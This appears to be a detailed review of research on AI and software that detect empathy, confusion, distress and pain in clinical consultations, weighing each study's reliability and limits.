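In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models agree with experts as closely as experts agree with each other. Three experts and three models scored 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support, using 21 questions from four scoring schemes. Pairs of experts had a median weighted kappa of 0.58, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60 against the experts. Crowd workers agreed with the experts less than the models did.

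The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because Kumar and colleagues scored the experts against one another in pairs but scored Gemini against the median of all three, which smooths out each expert's quirks. Gemini's performance is still impressive. Its agreement with the experts was generally high on the questions where they agreed with each other and low where they didn't.

| What the experts judged | Median weighted kappa between experts |
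|---|---|
| Whether the reply gave practical advice | 0.77 |
| Whether it explored the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| Whether it used paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding | 0.43 |
| Whether it communicated an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 |

Experts agreed well about questions and advice, which are easy to identify in a text. They agreed much less about whether someone had shown understanding, which is central to most definitions of empathy. A better model can't resolve this disagreement, because there is no settled answer to check its output against. In one of the schemes, experts had to judge whether a reply would make the other person feel understood, but they could only guess at that person's reaction.

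A model that agrees closely with trained raters may still be a poor measure of what patients experience. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.7 with raters' scores and no other connection with patients' views. In a study like Burt and colleagues', where the correlation between raters' and patients' scores was 0.29, the model's expected correlation with patients' scores would be 0.7 × 0.29, or about 0.2. A model could do better if it detected something that matters to patients but raters overlook, and some evidence suggests that the voice contains such a signal.

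### Feedback from the voice

*Artificial intelligence-generated feedback on social signals in patient-provider communication* (2024) describes an approach meant to make clinicians aware of bias in how they treat patients. The researchers built models from 145 primary care visits, worked with 24 clinicians on how to present the results, and evaluated the approach in 108 new visits.

The models scored dominance, warmth, engagement and interactivity. None of these is empathy, though a clinician's warmth probably comes closest. In the new visits, the models generalised better for clinician dominance, clinician engagement and patient warmth. Clinician warmth was not among these, so the results offer less support for the label a hospital interested in empathy would want.

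Clinicians found raw non-verbal cues hard to interpret and liked the idea of personal dashboards. *ConverSense*, the web application used in this work, displays the four signals within a visit and across visits. Clinicians who tried it needed to see the feedback in the context of the visit. That context matters because a drop in warmth may mean only that the doctor was listening to the patient's chest.

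Surchat and colleagues tested a simpler vocal measure alongside five others, in 244 filmed consultations with 61 Swiss family doctors. Software measured the pitch of both voices every quarter of a second, and the researchers calculated how closely the two pitches rose and fell together over the visit. This measure, "vocal synchrony", runs from −1, when one pitch rises as the other falls, to 1, when they move together perfectly. Afterwards, patients rated their satisfaction, the quality of the consultation and their trust in the doctor.

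The table gives the odds ratio for a patient awarding the top mark when each measure rises by one point.

| Measure of the doctor's empathy | Satisfaction | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's own rating of concern for others | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Doctor's own rating of perspective-taking | 1.10 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Test of reading emotion from photographs | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Empathic statements (RIAS) | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
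| Observers' overall rating | 1.76 | 1.21 | 1.09 |
| Vocal synchrony | 4.59 | 11.69 | 3.61 |

Only vocal synchrony had a statistically significant relationship with any of the patients' ratings, and it was related to all three. Its odds ratios are misleadingly large because they are for a full-point difference, which is the difference between no synchrony and perfect synchrony. A typical difference between consultations was about a quarter of a point, for which the odds ratios are about 1.5, 1.8 and 1.4. The same adjustment reduces the observers' odds ratio for satisfaction from 1.76 to about 1.5, equal to the figure for synchrony, but the observers' estimate is too imprecise to rule out no relationship.

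Doctors correctly identified about 18 of 24 photographed facial expressions, and those who did better didn't get detectably better ratings. The test wasn't very consistent, so it could have missed a weak link. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that giving doctors software to read faces will, by itself, make patients feel better cared for.

Synchrony also isn't the same as empathy, because both speakers contribute to it and the patient may be adapting to the doctor. Male doctors had higher synchrony than female doctors (0.41 against 0.29), although the women rated their own concern for others higher. Surchat and colleagues suggest that patients may adjust their voices more to male doctors because of the authority they attribute to them. They propose synchrony as an inexpensive indicator of the quality of the relationship. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but synchrony alone doesn't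 show that a doctor is empathic.

### Smiles and mimicry in Taipei

Two studies from dermatology clinics in Taipei rely on facial expressions instead. In one, *Emotion recognition in doctor-patient interactions from real-world clinical video database* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), two cameras filmed four doctors and 348 patients in 2019. Software assigned basic emotions to the doctor's and patient's faces every second. In the 326 videos analysed, doctors showed more anger, happiness, disgust and sadness than patients, who showed more surprise. Patients' faces looked happier in the second half of the visit, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign of a good doctor-patient relationship.

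A patient's smile is evidence of a good relationship with the doctor only if the software labelled the face correctly, the patient felt happy, and the doctor's manner was the reason. Each of these is doubtful. Patients may smile near the end of a consultation because the rash turned out to be harmless, because they can go home, or because people smile when they say goodbye. The software may label a doctor as angry when he is frowning in concentration over a mole. Doctors may also have seemed more emotional only because they talked more, since speech moves the mouth.

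The findings about doctors are also limited because they come from only four people, one or two of whom may simply have expressive faces. Including more patients would not solve this problem.

The same reasoning could penalise good care. If a doctor's kindness allows a patient to cry about a disfiguring disease, the patient's face will look sadder in the second half of the visit. Huang and colleagues suggest the technology could become an accessible tool for evaluating relationships between doctors and patients, but this use might conflict with the European Union's ban on inferring emotions at work. Researchers would first need to show that smiles late in a visit predict patients' CARE scores after accounting for the diagnosis and who was talking.

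People tend to copy the expressions of those they are with, and earlier research links this mimicry to empathy. The second study, *Facial Mimicry and Doctor-Patient Satisfaction* (2024), analysed 315 videos to measure how long doctors mirrored their patients' expressions. It found no correlation between this duration and patients' satisfaction. Doctors' satisfaction was lower when patients looked sad or neutral.

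This result gives no support for treating mimicry as evidence of empathy in a clinic. It doesn't prove that mimicry is irrelevant, because satisfaction isn't the same as feeling understood, and four doctors may not differ enough for a link to appear.

Mimicry is also easy to overcount. If a doctor and a patient each smile 30% of the time, independently of each other, they will both be smiling 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), or 54 seconds of a ten-minute visit. Researchers can estimate this chance overlap by pairing each doctor's recording with a different patient's and counting the matches. The doctor and patient may also both smile at a joke without either copying the other.

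### When words, voice and face lead to different labels

In *Mixed Signals*, Srikanth, Chen and Hirschberg (2025) studied how empathy is labelled when a speaker's words conflict with their voice or behaviour, as when a doctor says "I'm sorry to hear that" in a flat voice while looking at a screen. They trained separate models on text, sound and video, plus one that combined all three, to label short video segments "empathetic" or "neutral". The 1,718 segments came from YouTube videos of therapy role-plays, interviews, talks and drama.

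| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 75% | 0.73 |
| Sound | 72% | 0.71 |
| Video | 77% | 0.77 |
| All three combined | 76% | 0.72 |

Combining the sources gave no improvement over video alone. The models had similar overall scores but often disagreed about individual segments. Text and sound led to different labels in 34% of cases, text and video in 32%, and sound and video in 25%. A hospital that switched from analysing transcripts to video could therefore see about a third of its empathy labels change with no obvious change in accuracy.

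The video model's score may be too high. Srikanth and colleagues randomly divided segments from only 65 videos between training and testing, so segments from the same video could have appeared in both. If they did, the model could have scored well by recognising a therapist's office or a particular speaker instead of empathy.

The researchers also had two people label 204 segments, first from one source and then from the full video. The table gives the two labellers' agreement as Cohen's kappa.

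| Which model was right | Agreement from one source | Agreement from the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Both the single-source and the combined model | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Only the combined model | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Only the single-source model | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Seeing the whole video made annotators agree more on segments where the models agreed, and less where the models disagreed. The figures are rough, because each row rests on about 50 segments and a single pair of annotators, one of whom was an author of the paper. But the pattern suggests that many disagreements between models occur where the behaviour is ambiguous, and are not just software errors.

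Data from real care are scarce. *Empathy Level Prediction in Multi-Modal Scenario with Supervisory Documentation Assistance* (2025) describes MEDIC, a set of 771 counselling clips with video, sound and text, as the only known public collection of its kind. Trained annotators labelled the clips for empathy. The original sessions also have supervisors' written comments on the counsellor's empathy, which the researchers use to help predict the labels. An ordinary clinic would have no such comments on a new visit, so it would need to know how well the model performs without them.

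Disagreement between models could still help a researcher decide which moments a person should review. A single reviewer wouldn't settle the disagreements, though, because two people who watched the disputed YouTube segments in full agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. The researcher could instead play those moments back to the patient soon after the visit and ask whether the doctor had seemed to understand.

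## Confusion as not understanding, uncertainty or disorientation

Confusion often means that a patient doesn't understand the clinician, but the word can also describe uncertainty or disorientation. A patient may understand everything the clinician says and still be unsure whether to have an operation. A patient with delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness that an infection or a drug can cause, may not know what day it is or why a doctor is in the room. A doctor can't act on the label "confused" without finding out which of these applies.

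### Six explanations for one furrowed brow

Suppose a camera films a 70-year-old man while his doctor explains a new heart tablet. The patient lowers his brows, narrows his eyes, pauses for three seconds and then says "Right."

| What may be happening | What would help him |
|---|---|
| He didn't follow the explanation | A simpler explanation |
| He followed it but doesn't know whether he wants the tablet | A talk about benefits and side effects |
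| He has delirium and has lost track of where he is | An urgent medical assessment |
| He is concentrating | A few seconds of silence |
| His back hurts | Attention to the pain |
| He can't hear the doctor | Clearer speech or a hearing aid |

The lowered brow (action unit 4) occurs in states including anger, confusion, concentration, scepticism, pain and physical effort, according to *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections*. *A Comparison of Online Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and the Nonverbal Responses* (2019) describes research on students who listened to information while solving a task. Those who frowned more tended to feel more capable, which the researchers attributed to mental effort rather than frustration.

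The rest of the recording may narrow the possibilities that the frown and the word "Right" leave open. A man who says "Pardon?" probably didn't hear, and one who winces whenever he shifts in his chair is probably in pain.

### Whether confusion is an emotion

Confusion is not one of Ekman's six basic emotions. Some researchers call it an "epistemic emotion", or an emotion about knowledge, although *Transferring Studies Across Embodiments* (2022) notes that confusion has several competing formal definitions. It can be a sign of engagement just before someone learns something, or accompany boredom and giving up. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a mixture of thought and feeling, and cites a 2003 study by Paul Rozin and Adam Cohen in which American college students often chose "confusion" to describe the expressions they observed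 on other people's faces.

Confusion can reasonably count as an emotion when it means feeling lost, but not when it means misunderstanding, because a person can misunderstand a treatment plan while feeling sure they understand it. Confusion can also mean delirium, which is a medical condition regardless of what the patient feels.

There is some evidence that the feeling of confusion has a typical facial expression. *ConfusionBench* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Sidney D'Mello and Arthur Graesser, who study emotion in learning. The most reliable facial signs were a lowered brow and tightened eyelids (action unit 7), especially together. A raised upper lip and pressed lips were weaker signs. The man in the example shows both of the most reliable signs, but someone squinting to read a leaflet might show them too.

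### Students at computers

Much of the research on detecting confusion uses recordings of students learning on computers. DAiSEE, a widely used collection, has 9,068 ten-second clips of 112 people, which crowd annotators labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration. Dong and colleagues found its labels unreliable. Some clips labelled as confused show no sign of confusion, while some that do show it aren't labelled as confused. Giving each ten-second clip a single label also obscures cues that last only a second or two.

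They therefore built a stricter test from the same recordings. Two vision-language models, Qwen and then Gemini 3 Flash, picked out likely moments of confusion. Two researchers narrowed these to 301 two-second clips, and two experts agreed that 224 showed confusion. The team added 226 clips without confusion and ran both models on the full set.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL (4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion clips found, of 224 | 199 | 118 |
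| Other clips wrongly flagged, of 226 | 66 | 33 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 69% |

Gemini's score is probably too high. Gemini had already flagged every confusion clip in the test during selection, so any confusion it missed at that stage never entered the test. Most of the other clips were also easy, because the researchers chose 195 of them for showing none of the known signs of confusion. The test therefore includes few of the frowns of concentration that would make the task hard in a clinic. Even so, Gemini flagged at least 35 of those 195 clips.

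A more realistic test used ten five-minute recordings containing 101 spells of confusion. Gemini reported 201 spells, 77 of which overlapped at least loosely with a real one. This count slightly understates Gemini's performance, because in one recording the student counted as confused for the whole five minutes, and Gemini split this single spell into 22 short ones, all of which counted as errors.

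Scoring each two-second segment avoids this problem. Gemini found 66% of the confused segments, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 28% of the rest. They also imply that the students were confused for about 53% of the time, probably far more than most patients would be. If a patient were confused in 50 of 1,000 segments, a model with the same error rates would correctly flag 33 of them and wrongly flag about 265 others, so only 11% of its flags would be right.

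The experts judged visible signs, and nobody asked the students whether they had understood, so the test measures perceived confusion at best.

### Robots and advertisements

Janssens and colleagues collected reports from the people they filmed. Forty participants each had six conversations about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant comment. After each exchange, participants could press a button to report that the robot had made a mistake, and they did so in 27% of 2,600 exchanges. The best model trained on the videos had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing.

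Human raters also did badly when they tried to judge whether the robot had made a mistake. Seventeen raters watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and were right 56% of the time on average, whereas answering "no mistake" every time would have been right 70% of the time. They agreed with one another no more than would be expected by chance. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it.

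That conclusion fits the data, but it only partly concerns confusion. Someone can understand a robot and still find its comment irrelevant. People may also show more to a human doctor than to a robot, and the button gave these participants another way to complain.

The same method had a higher AUC, 0.78, on a set of 139 short clips from an online library of animated images, in which people made obviously confused or neutral faces. This shows that the method can detect exaggerated confusion, though only about 28 of the clips were used for testing.

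Commercial software has used a looser standard. *AFFDEX 2.0* (2022) compared the faces of people watching 19 confusing and 21 non-confusing advertisements, and found six combinations of action units that distinguished the two groups. The software reports confusion when any of the six appears. It did better than chance and better than the lowered brow alone, which some of the company's partners had been using as a confusion score. But the comparison established only which advertisement someone was watching, and a viewer can follow a confusing advertisement or get lost in a clear one.

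### GPT-4 and human viewers on film dialogue

Zhou and colleagues, who found that images helped models with some emotions and hindered them with others, also reported results for confusion. Thirty-six people read dialogue from 15 Chinese-language films, with three still frames for each line, and judged what the speaker felt. They chose up to three of 16 labels, and the researchers converted these choices into shares adding up to 1. GPT-4 with vision received the same material and gave a probability for each label.

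| Average share given to "confusion" | Judging the speaker |
|---|---|
| Human viewers | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 with vision, frames only | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 with vision, dialogue only | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 with vision, both | 0.13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, both | 0.19 |

The gap between 0.13 and 0.09 was modest but statistically significant (p = 0.005). It was the same size when people and the model judged the feelings of the listener, whose position is closer to that of a patient hearing an explanation.

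The study had no right answers, so these figures show that GPT-4 favoured "confusion" more than these viewers did, not that the viewers were right. The different answer formats don't easily explain the gap, because spreading the probabilities more evenly would have moved every label towards one-sixteenth, or about 0.06, and lowered the share for confusion. The gap also appeared with dialogue alone, so misread faces can't fully explain it.

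Newer models may not share this tendency. A clinic could check by having people and the model label the same sample of its recordings. Without this check, a report that the clinic's patients are often confused might partly reflect the model's overuse of the word.

### Why these results may not carry over to patients

A student working alone at a computer faces the camera, has no reason to look polite, and expects difficult material. A patient sitting with a doctor may be frightened or in pain, may look at the floor, and may be trying to take in bad news and dosage instructions at the same time. Film actors, by contrast, must make confusion obvious to an audience.

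No published study appears to have tested confusion labels on real medical consultations. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) comes closest because it uses patients' phone calls with an automated assistant, but its models label frustration. A patient may be frustrated without being confused, for example when he understood a question the first time and has to answer it again.

The Mayo Clinic project could provide such a test if its team added a measure of what patients understood to the survey.

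### Patients who hide that they are lost

Many patients conceal their confusion, which is what the software would be looking for. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed two online samples of American adults, one with an average age of 36 and the other aged 50 or over. In the first sample, 31.8% had at some time avoided telling a clinician that they didn't understand instructions, compared with 24.3% in the second. Common reasons for withholding information of any kind included not wanting to seem difficult, take up time or look stupid.

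Neither sample was random, and "ever" covers a lifetime of appointments, so these figures don't show how often it happens in a single visit. They may also be too low, because people who hide things from doctors may also hide them when surveyed.

For *How the stigma of low literacy can impair patient-professional spoken interactions*, Easton, Entwistle and Williams (2013) interviewed 29 adults in Dundee who had sought help with reading, writing or numbers. Several pretended to understand their doctors. One teenager would say "Yeah, okay" and go home not knowing what the doctor had meant. Others gave short answers so that they could leave sooner. Many traced the habit to humiliation at school. The sample can't show how common this is. *Shame, health literacy and consent* warns that such patients may even agree to procedures they don't understand.

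A patient who pretends to understand will probably nod and smile. Listeners nod to show that they have understood, and *ConfusionBench* usually treated a smile as a reason to exclude a clip from the confused group. Software trained on such clips could learn to miss these patients. *Health literacy competency requirements for health professionals*, a Taiwanese list of skills, includes knowing that "you can't tell who has low health literacy by looking".

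### Asking patients to explain the plan

Teach-back checks understanding directly. The clinician explains something, asks the patient to put it in their own words, corrects any mistake and asks again. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends introducing this as a check on how well the doctor and patient are communicating, which may spare the patient some shame.

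*Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, an interview study, describes a doctor who told a man with diabetes to add metformin to the glipizide he was already taking. Three months later, the man's blood sugar was still high because he had thought the new drug replaced the old one. Since he had apparently felt no confusion, even software that detected every feeling of confusion would have missed this misunderstanding, which teach-back can find.

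A doctor's impression is no substitute for checking what the patient understands. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of patients could recall it correctly.

Counting a patient's questions is easier than teach-back, and software could do it from a transcript, but the count is hard to interpret. A patient may ask many questions because she understands the plan well enough to see its problems. *Health literacy reductionism*, a 2026 paper, argues that silence is often a defence against humiliation and doesn't necessarily mean the patient hasn't understood.

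Testing recall after the visit measures memory as well as understanding. Patients immediately forget 40% to 80% of the medical information they hear, according to research cited in *Sharing Annotated Audio Recordings of Clinic Visits With Patients*. A patient who can't name the dose that evening may have understood it during the visit.

Teach-back is therefore the best of these reference standards for understanding. To use it, researchers would list the points a patient needs to know, such as which tablet to stop and when to come back. They would score the patient's first answer on each point, before the clinician corrects it, and compare the score with the software's labels from when the clinician explained that point. Asking the patient separately whether they had felt lost would show whether the software detects the feeling, the misunderstanding or neither.

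The method is an imperfect standard because it has no agreed definition, so two teams may score the same answer differently. Patients may also stumble over something they understand because they are nervous, or repeat an explanation without understanding it. The method also can't identify uncertainty or disorientation. A patient can explain both treatments correctly and still not know which to choose. A doctor can identify this uncertainty by asking the patient, but delirium needs a clinical assessment.

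Evidence that teach-back improves care is promising but incomplete. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, a review of randomised trials, found that teach-back may be especially useful for medication. However, many of the programmes combined it with other measures, so its own effect is hard to isolate. Doctors may avoid teach-back because it can sound condescending. One expert in the interview study guessed that about 20% of doctors use it.

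Until a study shows otherwise, asking every patient about the most important instruction is safer than having software choose which patients to ask, and it lets the doctor correct a mistake on the spot. Using software to choose would save a busy clinic effort only if most unflagged patients had understood, and the software is least likely to flag patients who nod, smile and say "okay", even if they haven't understood.

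## Distress and pain

A clinician who sees the label "distressed" needs to know what kind of distress it refers to. The patient may be briefly upset, have felt anxious or hopeless for months, have a psychiatric disorder such as major depression, or be in physical pain. These often occur together, but they require different kinds of help, and researchers measure them differently.

| Kind of distress | How long it lasts | Usual measure |
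|---|---|---|
| Passing upset | Seconds to hours | Trained coders' ratings of a recording, or the patient's account of that moment |
| Lasting psychological distress | Weeks or months | A questionnaire about recent weeks, such as the ten-question Kessler scale |
| Psychiatric disorder | Weeks to years | A diagnostic interview |
| Physical pain | Seconds to years | The patient's rating from 0 to 10, or an observer's checklist if the patient can't answer |

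How a patient appears during an appointment may not reflect how they feel the rest of the time. A woman who cries when a nurse mentions her late husband may feel fine by lunchtime, and a man who has slept badly and worried for two months may joke throughout his appointment. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms over two weeks, and a short video can't capture those that occur mostly outside the clinic, such as poor sleep and loss of appetite.

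A model's performance on one kind of distress gives little idea of how it would do on another. For example, the balanced accuracy of about 0.66 for patient distress on RIAS-coded visits is for detecting upset that coders heard in three-minute slices, not depression or pain.

Distress and pain also differ in their outward signs. *OpenAHBU* (2026), a paper on software for analysing faces, describes an experiment in which patients with major depression smiled less intensely than healthy people when looking at faces and cartoons. Pain usually moves the face, for example by lowering the brow and tightening the eyes, so a model trained on pained faces could miss a depressed patient whose face hardly moves. It could also wrongly flag a patient who feels sick, because pain and disgust share several action units, although people tighten their eyes more in pain.

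### Gemini models on gestures and voices

Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, tested whether AI models recognise negative emotions as well as positive ones. They gave three of Google's Gemini models 36 silent videos of actors gesturing, shown only from the neck down, and 42 voice recordings. In the recordings, actors spoke meaningless sentences, so only their tone conveyed the emotion.

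For each item, the model chose from the intended emotion, four other emotions and "none of the above". It answered 20 times per item, with no memory of its earlier answers. The human scores came from older studies in which 1,231 people judged gestures and 427 judged voices in the same format.

| Share of correct answers | Humans | Gemini Pro 2 | Gemini Flash 2 | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
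| Positive gestures | 76% | 85% | 80% | 64% |
| Negative gestures | 77% | 59% | 51% | 53% |
| All gestures | 77% | 71% | 65% | 60% |
| Positive voices | 45% | 53% | 57% | 36% |
| Negative voices | 46% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| All voices | 45% | 47% | 45% | 36% |

Pro 2 scored nine percentage points higher than people on positive gestures and 18 points lower on negative ones. A hospital that compared only the overall gesture scores would see a six-point gap and might consider the model nearly as good as a person, without knowing that the errors were concentrated among the patients the hospital most wanted to find.

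The pattern was weaker for voices. Pro 2 and Flash 2 did better on positive voices than on negative ones, but neither was significantly worse than people on the negative ones. Pro 1.5 showed no significant difference between positive and negative voices.

A distressed patient may still be noticed when a model gets the emotion wrong. The models often labelled sad gestures "disgusted" and frightened ones "ashamed", and a nurse who reviewed every negative label would still find those patients. Labels such as "happy" or "surprised" are more worrying because that review would miss them. No model recognised "hurt" from gestures, and Pro 1.5 labelled it either "happy" or "unfriendly". The published figures also imply that Flash 2 and Pro 1.5 were wrong about both neutral voices every time. Two recordings are too few to show much, but the result is worth following up because a flat voice can be a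 sign of depression.

Piterman and colleagues think the most likely cause is the stage of training in which companies reward models for answers that people like, which may favour agreeable answers. They did not test this explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after that stage.

The actors in the study performed the gestures at high intensity. Real patients' gestures are often subtler, so the models might miss more distress in a clinic, although there they could also use the patient's face and words. Piterman and colleagues chose only items that 40% to 95% of people had recognised, which favours the humans because the models' answers played no part in the choice.

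The sample was also small, since each model's 400 answers on negative gestures came from only 20 videos. The significance tests treated repeated answers to the same video as independent. With so few videos, leaving out the two "hurt" videos would raise Pro 2's score on negative gestures from 59% to 65%. The team tested the models in February and March 2025, and all three are now several generations old. Newer models may have a smaller gap or none, but a clinic can find out only by scoring positive and negative emotions separately.

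### How action units become a pain score

Pain is the most developed case of automated distress detection, partly because researchers agree fairly well on which facial movements go with it. The standard formula is the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index, which Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAIN*, set out as follows:

pain index = brow lowering + the larger of cheek raising and eyelid tightening + the larger of nose wrinkling and upper lip raising + eye closure

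Each movement scores from 0 to 5, except eye closure, which scores 0 or 1, so the index runs from 0 to 16. A patient who lowers her brow (3), tightens her eyelids (4), raises her upper lip slightly (2) and closes her eyes (1) would score 10. A person who made the same face in disgust, but with open eyes, would score 9.

The formula also misses some expressions of pain. *OpenAHBU* cites a study that found several distinct patterns of facial response to painful heat, including one that combined tightened eyes with an open mouth. Because the formula doesn't include mouth opening, a patient who gasps in pain may get a low score.

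*ReMiX-MAE* (2026) calculated the index for clinical videos and found almost no high-pain frames in most recordings. Pain appeared as brief peaks, which averaging would nearly erase. The software had no measure of lasting eye closure, so the study used a signal related to blinking, and an ordinary blink could therefore raise the score.

Severe pain is also rare in training data. *Pain in 3D* (2025) points out that researchers can't ethically cause severe pain in order to film it. They can apply measured heat, but its strength doesn't necessarily match the pain people feel or show.

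### FaceReader on real pain

FaceReader 7, the program that labelled 79% of posed emotions as intended, did much worse on real pain. In *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues (2022) applied heat to the lower legs of 40 healthy adults, ten times each, at 3°C above each person's pain threshold. Two certified coders and FaceReader then scored the 400 five-second clips.

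| Movement | Share of coders' findings that FaceReader also found | Share of FaceReader's findings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Brow lowering | 63% | 67% |
| Cheek raising | 15% | 67% |
| Eyelid tightening | 36% | 44% |
| Nose wrinkling | 32% | 45% |
| Upper lip raising | 27% | 54% |
| Eye closure | 71% | 19% |
| Average of all 20 movements | 36% | 43% |

FaceReader's average F1 score was 0.32, about half the 0.63 it reached on posed emotions. It detected movements relevant to pain better than other movements, but still missed most of them. Lautenbacher and colleagues consider this the wrong kind of error for screening, because a nurse can check a false alarm but won't know about pain that the software missed. They conclude that a person needs to check FaceReader's coding of pain.

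Half the participants were aged 20 to 39 and half 40 to 65. The facial movements FaceReader reported were correct significantly less often for the older group, but the share of actual movements it detected did not differ significantly between the groups. The older group's average age was 52, so the study can't show how well the software would work for an 85-year-old in a nursing home.

A newer version of FaceReader still has trouble detecting pained and older faces. Taati and colleagues ran FaceReader 9.1 on 10,710 AI-generated portraits. It failed to detect a face in 12.4% of the pained portraits, compared with 1.2% of the neutral ones, and in 6.8% of portraits of people aged 75 to 93, compared with 1.2% of those aged 20 to 35. The rates for real people may differ, but if software fails to detect faces distorted by pain, its output will have gaps when patients are in pain, which is when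 measurements matter most.

### Pain scores against patients' own ratings

Matching human coders helps, but is not enough, to show that software measures the pain patients feel. In *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026) compared their software with patients' own ratings in the recovery room of an Iranian hospital. Fifty patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 at five points in the half-hour after arriving from surgery, while a camera filmed their faces. The software first recorded each patient's resting face for about five seconds, then scored changes from it.

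The correlation between the software's scores and patients' ratings was 0.74, but both fell on average over the half-hour, with average pain dropping from 6.1 to 2.8. The published averages imply that this shared decline alone would produce a correlation of between 0.4 and 0.5, even if the software could not tell one patient from another at any given moment.

The software also identified only 44% of severe pain. The true figure could be lower or higher, because few ratings were severe and the researchers excluded three patients who needed opioids during the half-hour.

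The software multiplies the pain score by a number that depends on the emotion label, such as 1.3 for "angry" and 0.7 for "happy". This builds an assumption about emotion into a measure of pain and could hide some patients' pain. A patient in pain who smiles politely at the nurse, for example, could score 30% lower.

Systems can also perform much worse outside the setting where they were developed. Tarkhan and colleagues cite another program, EDi Pain, whose correlation with pain was 0.63 on a standard research dataset but only 0.22 among 931 emergency patients.

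Cori Espelien at the University of Virginia is developing similar software, using videos to link small facial movements to pain. She hopes to help patients including infants, people with dementia and those with breathing tubes, according to *Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026). She is still improving the model's accuracy and preparing to test it in clinical settings, so it is too early to tell how well it works for these patients.

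### PainChek

PainChek, a phone and tablet app from an Australian company, is already widely used. Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026), in *Pain in people with dementia*, analysed more than 2.1 million assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents. The app scans the face for three seconds and checks for nine action units. A staff member then completes a checklist of 33 other signs, such as groaning and restlessness. Each action unit or sign present adds one point, for a maximum of 42. A score of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain and 16 or more severe pain.

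PainChek's facial analysis can contribute only nine points, so it can't produce a rating above "mild" without the checklist. Evidence that PainChek works therefore mostly supports a structured assessment by a person, with some help from facial software.

The checklist also mixes pain with other kinds of distress. "Distressed", "confused" and "crying" each add a point. A frightened resident who showed all three and was also restless, paced, slept badly and resisted care would score 7, which counts as mild pain, but might not be in pain. Hoti and colleagues found that the odds of moderate or severe pain were 12 times as high when staff had ticked "distressed". They acknowledge that such links may be inflated because the pain score includes the same items.

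The main American study compared PainChek with the Abbey Pain Scale in 103 residents with moderate to severe dementia. Two people assessed each resident at the same time, one using PainChek and the other using the Abbey scale, on which an observer rates six signs of pain. The agreement figures below come from PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, and the predictive values come from *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025).

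| Pain level | Agreement with the Abbey scale | Predictive value of PainChek's rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 75.5% |
| Mild | 69.1% | 89% |
| Moderate | 75% | 82.8% |
| Severe | 83.3% | 38.3% |

The study met its targets for every level except mild pain. The results for severe pain are the least certain because few residents had it. On these estimates, most "severe" ratings would not match the Abbey scale. When staff repeated the assessment, only 25% of "severe" ratings were the same. The company warns users about this uncertainty.

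The Abbey scale is also only a modest reference standard. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, found limited evidence for it overall. Like PainChek, it records how much pain a person appears to be in rather than how much they feel.

In hospitals, PainChek may miss pain that other scales detect. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested it with 63 people with dementia in London. At rest, 86% of PainChek assessments indicated no pain, compared with 57% on the Abbey scale and 60% on PAINAD, another observer scale, but these figures don't show which tool was right.

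Two people using PainChek on the same resting patient chose the same pain level 78% of the time, but kappa was only 0.15 because almost every rating was "no pain". After the patient had moved, kappa rose to 0.42 and PainChek's correlation with PAINAD rose from 0.53 to 0.79. Sampson and colleagues conclude that the app is valid and reliable for these patients, but their evidence supports this better for assessments after movement than at rest.

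In October 2025 the American regulator, the FDA (2025), classified PainChek Adult as a Class II device, which allows the company to sell it subject to special controls. Trained staff may use it only for non-verbal nursing home residents with moderate to severe dementia, and only alongside other clinical information. These limits would exclude the hospital patients in London.

Australia's regulator, the TGA (2025), approved broader advertising wording that covers "other healthcare settings" and other communication disorders. According to PainChek's website, the app also meets regulatory standards in New Zealand, Canada, Singapore, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and the European Union. None of these approvals covers the detection of sadness, fear or depression.

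### Patients who cannot speak and patients who show little

Many people with advanced dementia can't reliably answer questions about pain. Taati and colleagues write that staff often fail to recognise or treat their pain, which can lead to agitation and aggression, and that many care homes don't assess it regularly because of the cost. Health professionals may also underestimate pain, sometimes in ways that depend on the patient's race.

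For patients who cannot describe their pain, the alternative to a facial score may be no assessment at all. PainChek takes about a minute, so staff could use it several times a day, including just after a resident has moved. Even an imperfect tool could improve these patients' care if it prompted staff to check for pain more often. This argument is much weaker for patients who can report pain themselves.

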